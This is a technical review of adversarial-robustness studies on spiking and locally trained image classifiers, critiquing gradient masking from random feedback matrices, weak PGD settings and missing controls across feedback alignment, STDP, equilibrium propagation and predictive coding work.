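Some of the feedforward and recurrent networks differ in more than recurrence, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. On MNIST, for example, the feedforward DFA network ran for three time steps and the recurrent one for 15. On CIFAR-10, the feedforward and recurrent networks had identical settings for FA, DFA and LE. Recurrence helped with DFA and LE but not with FA, which is weak evidence for a general benefit.

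Unequal clean accuracy is less of a concern here. The recurrent CIFAR-10 networks were 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more accurate than the feedforward ones, so dividing by clean accuracy doesn't give the recurrent networks an advantage.

Even with all the right weights, the hybrid attack could still be weaker on recurrent networks because of errors in its gradient. A recurrent layer sends its spikes back into itself, so the error signal passes through more surrogate derivatives on its way to the pixels. Each derivative is an approximation, and the approximation errors can build up. In the controlled experiment by Yin and colleagues, recurrence reduced robustness to randomly deleted events, which is another reason for caution.

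### The PGD test

Lin and Sengupta report the same pattern under PGD, with the hybrid attack doing more damage to locally trained networks than attacks through the training path. The random matrices distort the gradient at every step, so taking more steps doesn't correct the distortion.

Athalye and colleagues found that the slightly wrong gradient used in BPDA still leads to an adversarial example when its errors average out over many steps, provided that the approximation resembles the original function. A fixed random feedback matrix doesn't resemble the original function in a layer that hasn't aligned with it, and it repeats the same distortion at every step. An evaluator could run a thousand steps through the feedback path, satisfy every recommendation about step counts, and still miss the adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues warn of this kind of mistake when they call the items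 on their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient.

The PGD settings are also weak. The attack takes only three steps, with a step size of 0.07. If the step size is on the same 0 to 1 scale as the budget, it causes a different problem on each dataset.

On MNIST, three PGD steps can move a pixel by at most 0.21, or about 54/255, so PGD that starts from the original image can't use any budget beyond that. With a budget of 96/255, FGSM can move every pixel nearly twice as far. If PGD then did less damage than FGSM, or if its damage stopped growing with the budget, the result would look like gradient masking even in a network with perfect gradients.

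On CIFAR-10, a single step is larger than the whole budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The first step therefore pushes every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its allowed range, as FGSM does. If the gradient's sign then changes for a pixel, the next step moves that pixel to the opposite edge. Except for pixels close to black or white, the attack can't try intermediate values. It amounts to FGSM with two chances to reverse the change to each pixel, which is a poor way to search for the worst change to an image.

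These faults affect the hybrid version too, so it can be stronger than the other attacks in the study and still be far from the strongest possible attack. A smaller loss for FA, DFA or LE under hybrid PGD could mean that the network is harder to fool, or only that fooling it takes more than three steps.

### Attacks without the target's weights

In the black-box test, the attacker knows the target's architecture but not its weights. The attacker trains a separate network with the same layers and learning rule, uses FGSM to make adversarial examples on it, and feeds them to the target. In the hybrid version, the attacker copies the separate network's weights into a network with an ordinary backward pass and computes the gradient there.

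The hybrid version was again the stronger attack. The standard version is a poor check on gradient masking because it passes the error through random matrices in the source network, so its images are weak before they reach the target. If the white-box and black-box attacks both use feedback matrices, they can both fail for that reason, and the black-box result can then wrongly seem to confirm the white-box result.

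The term "transfer" is accurate here, because the source and target networks have different weights. However, each learning rule had its own source network, so a low loss could mean either that the target was resistant or that the source produced weak adversarial images. Testing every target on the same images could have measured robustness better. A pool of images from networks trained with all four rules would be fairer than images made on BP networks alone, which might favour the local rules.

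### Non-spiking networks

The hybrid attack also did more damage than the attack through the training path in non-spiking networks. These networks don't need a surrogate gradient because the derivative of an ordinary activation is available, so the forward-weight gradient is the true gradient of the loss. The failure of the standard attack therefore comes from the feedback matrices and doesn't depend on spikes. The feedback matrices probably also explain the robustness that Akrout and later Jiménez Sanfiz reported for FA.

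Lin and Sengupta found that the non-spiking networks were more vulnerable to hybrid FGSM than the spiking ones. They attribute this to spikes turning continuous values into discrete ones, which reduces the influence of a perturbation. Clean accuracy can't explain the gap, since the feedforward spiking and non-spiking BP networks are within 0.1 points of each other on CIFAR-10.

The quality of the gradient could explain the difference, since only the non-spiking networks have an exact one. A better surrogate gradient might remove much of the difference. The non-spiking networks provide more reliable evidence about learning rules than the spiking ones, because an attack on them has one fewer source of error.

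### A new kind of gradient masking?

Random feedback seems to fit one of the standard categories of gradient masking, contrary to Lin and Sengupta's claim. Athalye and colleagues count a defence among shattered gradients if it "causes a gradient to be *nonexistent or incorrect*", and an input gradient computed with the wrong matrices is incorrect.

A better argument for treating the case separately rests on an older definition that Athalye and colleagues quote, by which a defence masks its gradients if it "does not have useful gradients". A network trained with FA does have useful gradients, and the attacker can compute them with standard software.

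An attacker facing a defence with a non-differentiable layer has to find a smooth substitute for that layer, which may not be close enough. Attacking a non-spiking FA network requires no such approximation, because the correct matrix is the transpose of one that the network already uses. The threshold in a spiking network still needs a substitute, but this is also true of spiking networks trained with BP.

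Random feedback produces an incorrect gradient, as in the existing category of obfuscation, but the error comes from the evaluation, not the network. Calling it a new form of obfuscation could mislead readers into thinking that local learning hides a network's weaknesses.

### How the paper's claim changed

The paper's framing has moved in this direction. Its first version was titled *Toward Spiking Neural Network Local Learning Modules Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which presents resistance as something local learning might offer. An early version also concluded that learning rules with random matrices "improve robustness" against time-based and rate-based attacks, although it already included the hybrid attack that exposed the problem.

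The latest version has a neutral title and refers to "greater apparent robustness". It describes the failure of the standard attacks as gradient obfuscation and argues that locally trained networks need appropriate evaluation tools. It also says that local learning may introduce new vulnerabilities. The revised wording fits the evidence better, because the early conclusion took the failure of a weak attack as evidence that the network was robust.

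### A fixed surrogate and the missing tests

The hybrid attack corrects the weights in the backward pass but still depends on a surrogate gradient for the spikes. Özdenizci and Legenstein tried several surrogates to strengthen their attacks, but Lin and Sengupta don't report doing so.

A fixed surrogate might also fit some learning rules better than others. In the feedforward CIFAR-10 networks, BP and FA use a decay of 0.5, and DFA and LE use 0.9. Without spikes, a constant input builds up to twice its size with a decay of 0.5 and ten times its size with 0.9. Training can compensate with smaller weights, so the potentials may not be more widely spread in the DFA and LE networks. But if they are, a surrogate of fixed width would miss more of the neurons that an attacker could flip, and these networks would look more robust under the hybrid attack too.

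Wang and colleagues designed ASSG, a surrogate gradient that adapts its sharpness to each neuron, for this problem. It could replace the surrogate gradient in the hybrid attack's copy of the network without other changes, and SA-PGD could replace the three-step PGD. A query-based attack such as Square would provide a check that doesn't rely on gradients.

No published study appears to have run ASSG, SA-PGD or a query-based attack on spiking networks trained with FA, DFA or LE. Computing time is unlikely to be the reason. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured, 100 steps of SA-PGD with ASSG on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about ten minutes on one GPU, and LeNet-5 is a small network.

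## STDP, equilibrium propagation and predictive coding

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), equilibrium propagation and predictive coding are local learning methods that use no random feedback matrices, so a misleading feedback path can't explain any robustness they show. The last two also change how a network reaches its answer, because its layers exchange signals for many steps until they settle. A gain in robustness could therefore come from the settling instead of the learning rule.

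Researchers have attacked the following networks, of which only the first two were spiking at the time of the attack:

| Network | Spiking when attacked | How the classifier learned |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic spiking network | Yes | Maximum likelihood, without hidden layers |
| Spiking deep belief network | Yes | Contrastive divergence, then a supervised step |
| Network with a sleep phase | No | Backpropagation, then STDP |
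| Equilibrium propagation network | No | Equilibrium propagation |
| Classifier with predictive feedback | No | Backpropagation |
| Classifier behind a predictive coding filter | No | Backpropagation |

### Two small spiking networks

Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran (2018), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, describe their work as the first study of spiking networks under adversarial attack. They used USPS, a set of handwritten digits with 256 pixels each, and connected every pixel directly to one output neuron per class. These neurons fire at random, with a probability $\sigma(u)$ that rises smoothly with the potential $u$. Training makes a desired spike train $y$ more likely. If the answer is the neuron that spikes most, and each connection keeps a single record $P$ of its recent input spikes, the update is

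$$\Delta w_{ji} = \eta\sum_t \big(y_j[t]-\sigma(u_j[t])\big)\,P_i[t]$$

The rule is local only because the network has no hidden layer to send an error through. Backpropagation would produce the same update, so experiments on this network can't show whether local learning affects robustness.

At each step, the white-box attack tried every allowed spike change and kept the one that most increased the likelihood of the least likely class. It used the network's real likelihoods instead of gradients, so gradient masking couldn't weaken it. In a test with only the digits 5 and 7, each input had 2,048 entries (256 pixels over eight time steps). Changing ten entries, about 0.5%, reduced accuracy to 45%, which is below chance. Adversarial training raised this to 87%.

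With time-to-first-spike coding, five changes reduced accuracy to 34.2%, and adversarial training raised it to 77.5%. In a separate test with four digits, where the first neuron to spike determined the answer, Bagheri and colleagues found time-to-first-spike coding much less robust than rate coding. They did not test a non-spiking network.

Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019), in *Is Spiking Secure?*, compared a spiking deep belief network with a non-spiking network of the same size on MNIST. A deep belief network is a stack of two-layer networks, each of which learns to reproduce the statistics of its input. The rule, contrastive divergence, compares how often two connected neurons are active together when the network sees data and when it generates its own samples:

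$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\big(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{samples}}\big)$$

Here $v_i$ and $h_j$ are the activities of the two neurons, so the rule is local. A supervised step then trains the classifier. The spiking network had 96.2% clean accuracy, compared with 97.1% for the non-spiking network, which was trained with backpropagation.

The black-box attack tried raising and lowering each pixel in a small window, measured the effect on the output probabilities, and changed the ten most useful pixels by 10% of the brightness scale. It favoured pixels in high-contrast areas, where people are less likely to notice a change, and repeated these steps until a measure of visible distortion reached 22.

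Marchisio and colleagues report the results for a single test image, a 5 that the attack tried to turn into a 3.

| Search window | Non-spiking network | Spiking network |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 pixels | Fooled at step 14, distortion 20.2 | Not fooled |
| 7×7 pixels | Fooled at step 11, distortion 21.2 | Fooled at step 9, distortion 10.9 |

With the larger window, the spiking network failed at about half the distortion that made the non-spiking network fail. One step later, it correctly classified the digit as a 5 again, with the probability for a 5 rising from zero to 64.9%.

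Poisson coding may explain such jumps, because the difference between two presentations of the same image can be larger than the effect of changing one pixel. The published algorithm doesn't average over presentations, so it may often have picked the wrong pixels. Marchisio and colleagues end by asking what makes spiking networks more robust to targeted attacks, but results from one image can't establish that spiking networks are more robust.

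### A sleep phase with STDP

STDP itself features in the work of Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Biologically inspired sleep algorithm for increased generalization and adversarial robustness*. The idea comes from evidence that sleep helps animals to generalise what they have learned. The method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary non-spiking network with backpropagation.
2. Convert it to a spiking network and scale up its weights so that the later layers fire often.
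3. Feed it random spikes whose rates follow pixel brightness. Strengthen a connection when a spike from the sending neuron makes the receiving neuron fire, and weaken it when the receiving neuron fires without one.
4. Convert the network back to a non-spiking one and test it.

The attacked network is therefore an ordinary one with exact gradients, so the attacker needs neither a surrogate gradient nor a feedback matrix. Comparing the same network before and after sleep also isolates the effect of the sleep phase better than comparing two separately trained networks would.

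The table gives MNIST results from Tadros (2022), *Sleeping Networks*, a thesis that reprints the paper. The FGSM row gives the median budget needed to fool the network. The other rows give the median squared distance between the original and adversarial images, divided by the number of pixels. Higher numbers mean more robustness.

| Attack | Before sleep | After sleep |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.09 | 0.22 |
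| DeepFool | 0.0042 | 0.0484 |
| JSMA | 0.0477 | 0.0059 |
| Boundary | 0.0525 | 0.0488 |

DeepFool uses gradients to step towards the nearest estimated decision boundary, and JSMA uses them to find and change the most influential pixels. The Boundary attack uses only the model's predicted labels, starting from a random misclassified image and moving it closer to the original.

Sleep clearly helped against FGSM and DeepFool. Under JSMA, the median distance fell to an eighth, although the attack's success rate within its step limit also fell, from 95.6% of images to 73.0%. The FGSM result somewhat overstates the benefit, because the group chose the sleep settings for MNIST with a search that maximised robustness to FGSM on the training set. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, the FGSM budget rose only from 0.055 to 0.060.

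Much of the MNIST gain may arise because sleep made the network forget two digits. Clean accuracy fell to 80%, and Tadros reports that the network had essentially forgotten 8 and 9. These digits make up about 20% of the test images, so forgetting them is enough to explain the whole drop. A network that rarely outputs 8 or 9 is harder to fool on the remaining digits, because an attacker can no longer easily turn a 3 into an 8 or a 4 into a 9. The scores exclude images that the network misclassified before the attack, so the forgotten digits don't lower them. One could test this explanation by disabling the outputs for 8 and 9 in the original network and attacking it again.

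The Boundary attack results can't show whether the gain is real. Before sleep, the attack stopped at a squared distance of about 0.05, more than 12 times that of DeepFool and far from the closest adversarial examples. It therefore couldn't detect an improvement from 0.004 to 0.048. Tadros and colleagues cite small gains under this attack on the other two datasets as evidence against gradient masking.

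A classifier trained entirely with STDP would be a better test of the rule. Tadros, Krishnan and Bazhenov (2020), in *Simulated Sleep Helps to Generalize Knowledge in a Spiking Network*, trained one on MNIST and added a sleep phase, but tested it only on noisy and blurred images. Most of the benefit of sleep came from changes to the firing thresholds. With the new weights but the old thresholds, accuracy did not improve significantly.

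In 2023, *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Networks Through Sleep-Like Replay* (Delanois, Ahuja and colleagues) extended the sleep phase to convolutional layers, again testing only noise and blur. On CIFAR-10, sleep raised average accuracy from 27% to 31% but lowered accuracy on undistorted images from 72% to 57%. None of these experiments involved an attack on a classifier trained purely with STDP, so they provide almost no evidence on whether STDP makes a network harder to fool.

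### How equilibrium propagation trains a network

Equilibrium propagation trains a network whose connections work in both directions. Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, tested non-spiking networks of this kind. Leaving out convolution and pooling, the network has an energy-like function

$$\Phi = \sum_n s^{n+1}\cdot\big(W^{n+1}s^n\big)$$

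where $s^n$ is the activity of layer $n$ and $s^0$ is the image. At each step, every layer moves to $\partial\Phi/\partial s^n$, which combines a signal from the layer below with one from the layer above. The downward signal uses the transposed forward weights, so the method keeps the symmetry that feedback alignment removes.

Training has two phases:

1. In the free phase, the image stays fixed and the layers update until their activity stops changing.
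2. In the nudged phase, the loss joins the function with a small weight $\nu$, which pulls the output slightly towards the correct answer. The layers then settle again.

The version that Mansingh and colleagues used nudges the network once towards the answer and once away from it, and compares the two settled states:

$$\Delta W \propto \frac{1}{2\nu}\left(\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial W}\Big|_{+\nu}-\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial W}\Big|_{-\nu}\right)$$

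For a single connection, $\partial\Phi/\partial W$ is the product of the activities at its two ends, so the rule is local.

For example, a neuron with an input of 1, a weight of 0.5 and a target of 1 settles at 0.5 in the free phase. If the loss is half the squared error and the nudging strength $\nu$ is 0.1, the neuron settles at 0.545 when nudged towards the target and at 0.444 when nudged away. Dividing the difference by $2\nu = 0.2$ gives 0.505, compared with 0.5 for the exact gradient.

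With small nudges, equilibrium propagation therefore approximates the gradient that backpropagation through the settling steps would compute. Both methods would change the same network's weights in almost the same direction, which weakens the case that the rule itself has a special effect on robustness.

### Attacks through the settling steps

The attacker needs the gradient through the free phase, the only phase that runs when the network classifies an image. Mansingh and colleagues ran PGD with exact gradients through the settling steps. The attack grew stronger as they included more settling steps, and levelled off at about 60 to 70. This is good evidence that the attack covered the whole settling process and that the gradient did not vanish as the network settled. However, they ran PGD for only 20 iterations.

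The group compared the network with a feedforward network trained with backpropagation, a vision transformer, and two adversarially trained networks. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. The PGD budgets limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and the Square budgets limit the change to each pixel. Adversarial training used Euclidean budgets of 0.5 and 1.0.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 0.31 | PGD, 1.0 | Square, 3/255 | Square, 8/255 |
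|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 88 | 31 | 11 | 62 | 13 |
| Vision transformer | 85 | 48 | 19 | 50 | 15 |
| Equilibrium propagation | 88 | 63 | 15 | 81 | 47 |
| Adversarial training, 0.5 | 82 | 79 | 35 | 82 | 50 |
| Adversarial training, 1.0 | 74 | 76 | 52 | 77 | 55 |

The gain under Square is the most convincing result, since that attack uses no gradients. The gap of 34 points at 8/255 is too large to be sampling error on the 600 images tested. The network was also more accurate than the others under every kind of natural image corruption except changes in contrast.

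But the abstract's claim that such networks are about as robust as adversarially trained ones holds mainly for the Square attack. Under the larger PGD budget, equilibrium propagation was only 4 points ahead of backpropagation and far behind adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, equilibrium propagation had 24% accuracy under Square, compared with 12% for backpropagation. Under AutoAttack, which also uses gradients, they had 6% and 7%, while adversarial training with a budget of 1.0 had 26%. The settled network seems to resist small perturbations better, but the advantage disappears once the attack is strong enough.

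Some of the published figures should be treated with caution. The equilibrium propagation network's CIFAR-10 accuracies are identical under AutoAttack and PGD, even though the two attacks used different types of budget, so one row is probably a copying error. The network adversarially trained at 1.0 is more accurate under the weaker PGD attack than on clean images, so differences of a few points mean little.

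### The learning rule or the feedback?

Mansingh and colleagues suggest that both local learning and feedback connections contribute to robustness. They expect a small perturbation to fade as the network settles into the same state it would have reached from the clean image. They propose measuring how often this happens, but leave that to future work.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the learning rule from that of the feedback connections, because the backpropagation network has no feedback connections. That network also has batch normalisation after each convolutional layer. The missing control is a network with the same two-way connections and settling steps, trained by backpropagation through those steps. If it were equally robust, the learning rule would not be responsible for the robustness.

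Deep equilibrium models also settle to a fixed point, but they typically learn through backpropagation. According to Mansingh and colleagues, they are not robust without adversarial training or other additions, so settling alone doesn't seem to be enough for robustness. The comparison is only partial, though, because in these models a single layer settles by itself instead of exchanging signals with its neighbours.

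### Predictive feedback inside a classifier

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the prediction errors correct the layer that made the prediction. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) added such feedback to two non-spiking image classifiers, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They started from weights trained on ImageNet with backpropagation, kept these fixed, and trained only the new feedback weights to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above.

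After one ordinary forward pass, each layer updates its activity $e_n$ repeatedly:

$$e_n \leftarrow a\,W^f_n e_{n-1} + b\,d_n + (1-a-b)\,e_n - c\,\nabla\epsilon_{n-1}$$

The first term is the signal from the layer below, and the second is the prediction $d_n$ from the layer above. The third keeps part of the layer's previous activity. The last reduces the error $\epsilon_{n-1}$ in the layer's own prediction of the layer below.

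Suppose an attack raises a neuron's activity from 0.6 to 1, while the feedback still predicts 0.6. With the initial settings of Choksi and colleagues, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$, and without the correction term, the neuron settles at about 0.96, so the feedback removes a ninth of the change. The correction term and changes in the layers below could remove more.

This correction works best if the higher layers still represent the input roughly correctly. That is plausible for random noise, but a successful adversarial example changes the higher layers enough to alter the network's answer, so their feedback could support the wrong class.

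The experiment cleanly separates the effects of settling from those of learning. Before the first update, the network is identical to the original classifier, so any later change in robustness comes from the feedback and the settling. The classifier's weights were trained with backpropagation, so the result is not evidence for claims about training the classifier with local learning rules.

Choksi and colleagues ran targeted attacks, including BIM and PGD with a random start, on 1,000 ImageNet images that each network classified correctly at every timestep. On average, attack success fell over the timesteps, with reversals at some perturbation budgets. They also ran the label-only HopSkipJump attack on 100 images with EfficientNetB0. They acknowledge that both networks remain far less robust than the best adversarial defences.

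A full white-box attack must differentiate through every update up to the timestep under attack. The correction term is a gradient that depends on the image, so an attack that treated it as a constant would miss part of the image's effect. Mansingh and colleagues also warn that tests of *Predify* could be misleading because they covered very few timesteps. They lengthened the settling process until the attack stopped improving, and the same check would be useful here.

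### A predictive coding network in front of a classifier

Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, used a separate non-spiking predictive coding network as a filter. This network learns locally because each weight changes in proportion to the prediction error at one end and the activity at the other. Training and settling both reduce an energy proportional to the sum of the squared prediction errors.

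The filter works as follows:

1. Hold the network's input at the adversarial image and let the other layers settle.
2. Release the input, so that the image itself can change.
3. Let the network settle again, which moves the image towards one that the network can predict better.
4. Give the altered image to the ordinary classifier.

The table shows the percentage of attacked images that a convolutional classifier got wrong. The C&W attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. The other rows are averages over FGSM, BIM and PGD.

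| Dataset and attack | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, C&W | 74.0 | 11.6 |
| MNIST, other attacks | 22.4 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 100.0 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10, other attacks | 76.1 | 53.2 |

These figures cover only images that the predictive coding network classified correctly before the attack. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 22.6%, so the figures exclude most of that dataset. The filter also helped on a smaller sample of images that the network had misclassified.

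The filter did best against C&W, probably because that attack produces images that barely cross the decision boundary. Many small changes can push such an image back across it. Gaussian blur also restored some correct answers, though usually fewer than the filter did. Ganjidoost and Orchard describe the method as ineffective against FGSM, PGD and BIM.

Every attack in these tests targeted the classifier alone, as if the attacker didn't know about the filter. A white-box attacker could instead differentiate through the settling steps, or use less computation by applying BPDA and treating the filter as leaving the image unchanged on the backward pass. This approximation may work well because the filter's output is meant to resemble its input.

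Ganjidoost and Orchard also had the predictive coding network itself classify the adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, among images it had originally classified correctly, it misclassified 15.3% of the C&W versions made to fool the convolutional classifier. But this is a transfer test, and C&W images often transfer poorly. An attack on the predictive coding network itself, through all its settling steps, would test the robustness of a locally trained classifier. Comparing it with a network that had the same structure and settling process but was trained with backpropagation would then show whether the local rule made any difference.
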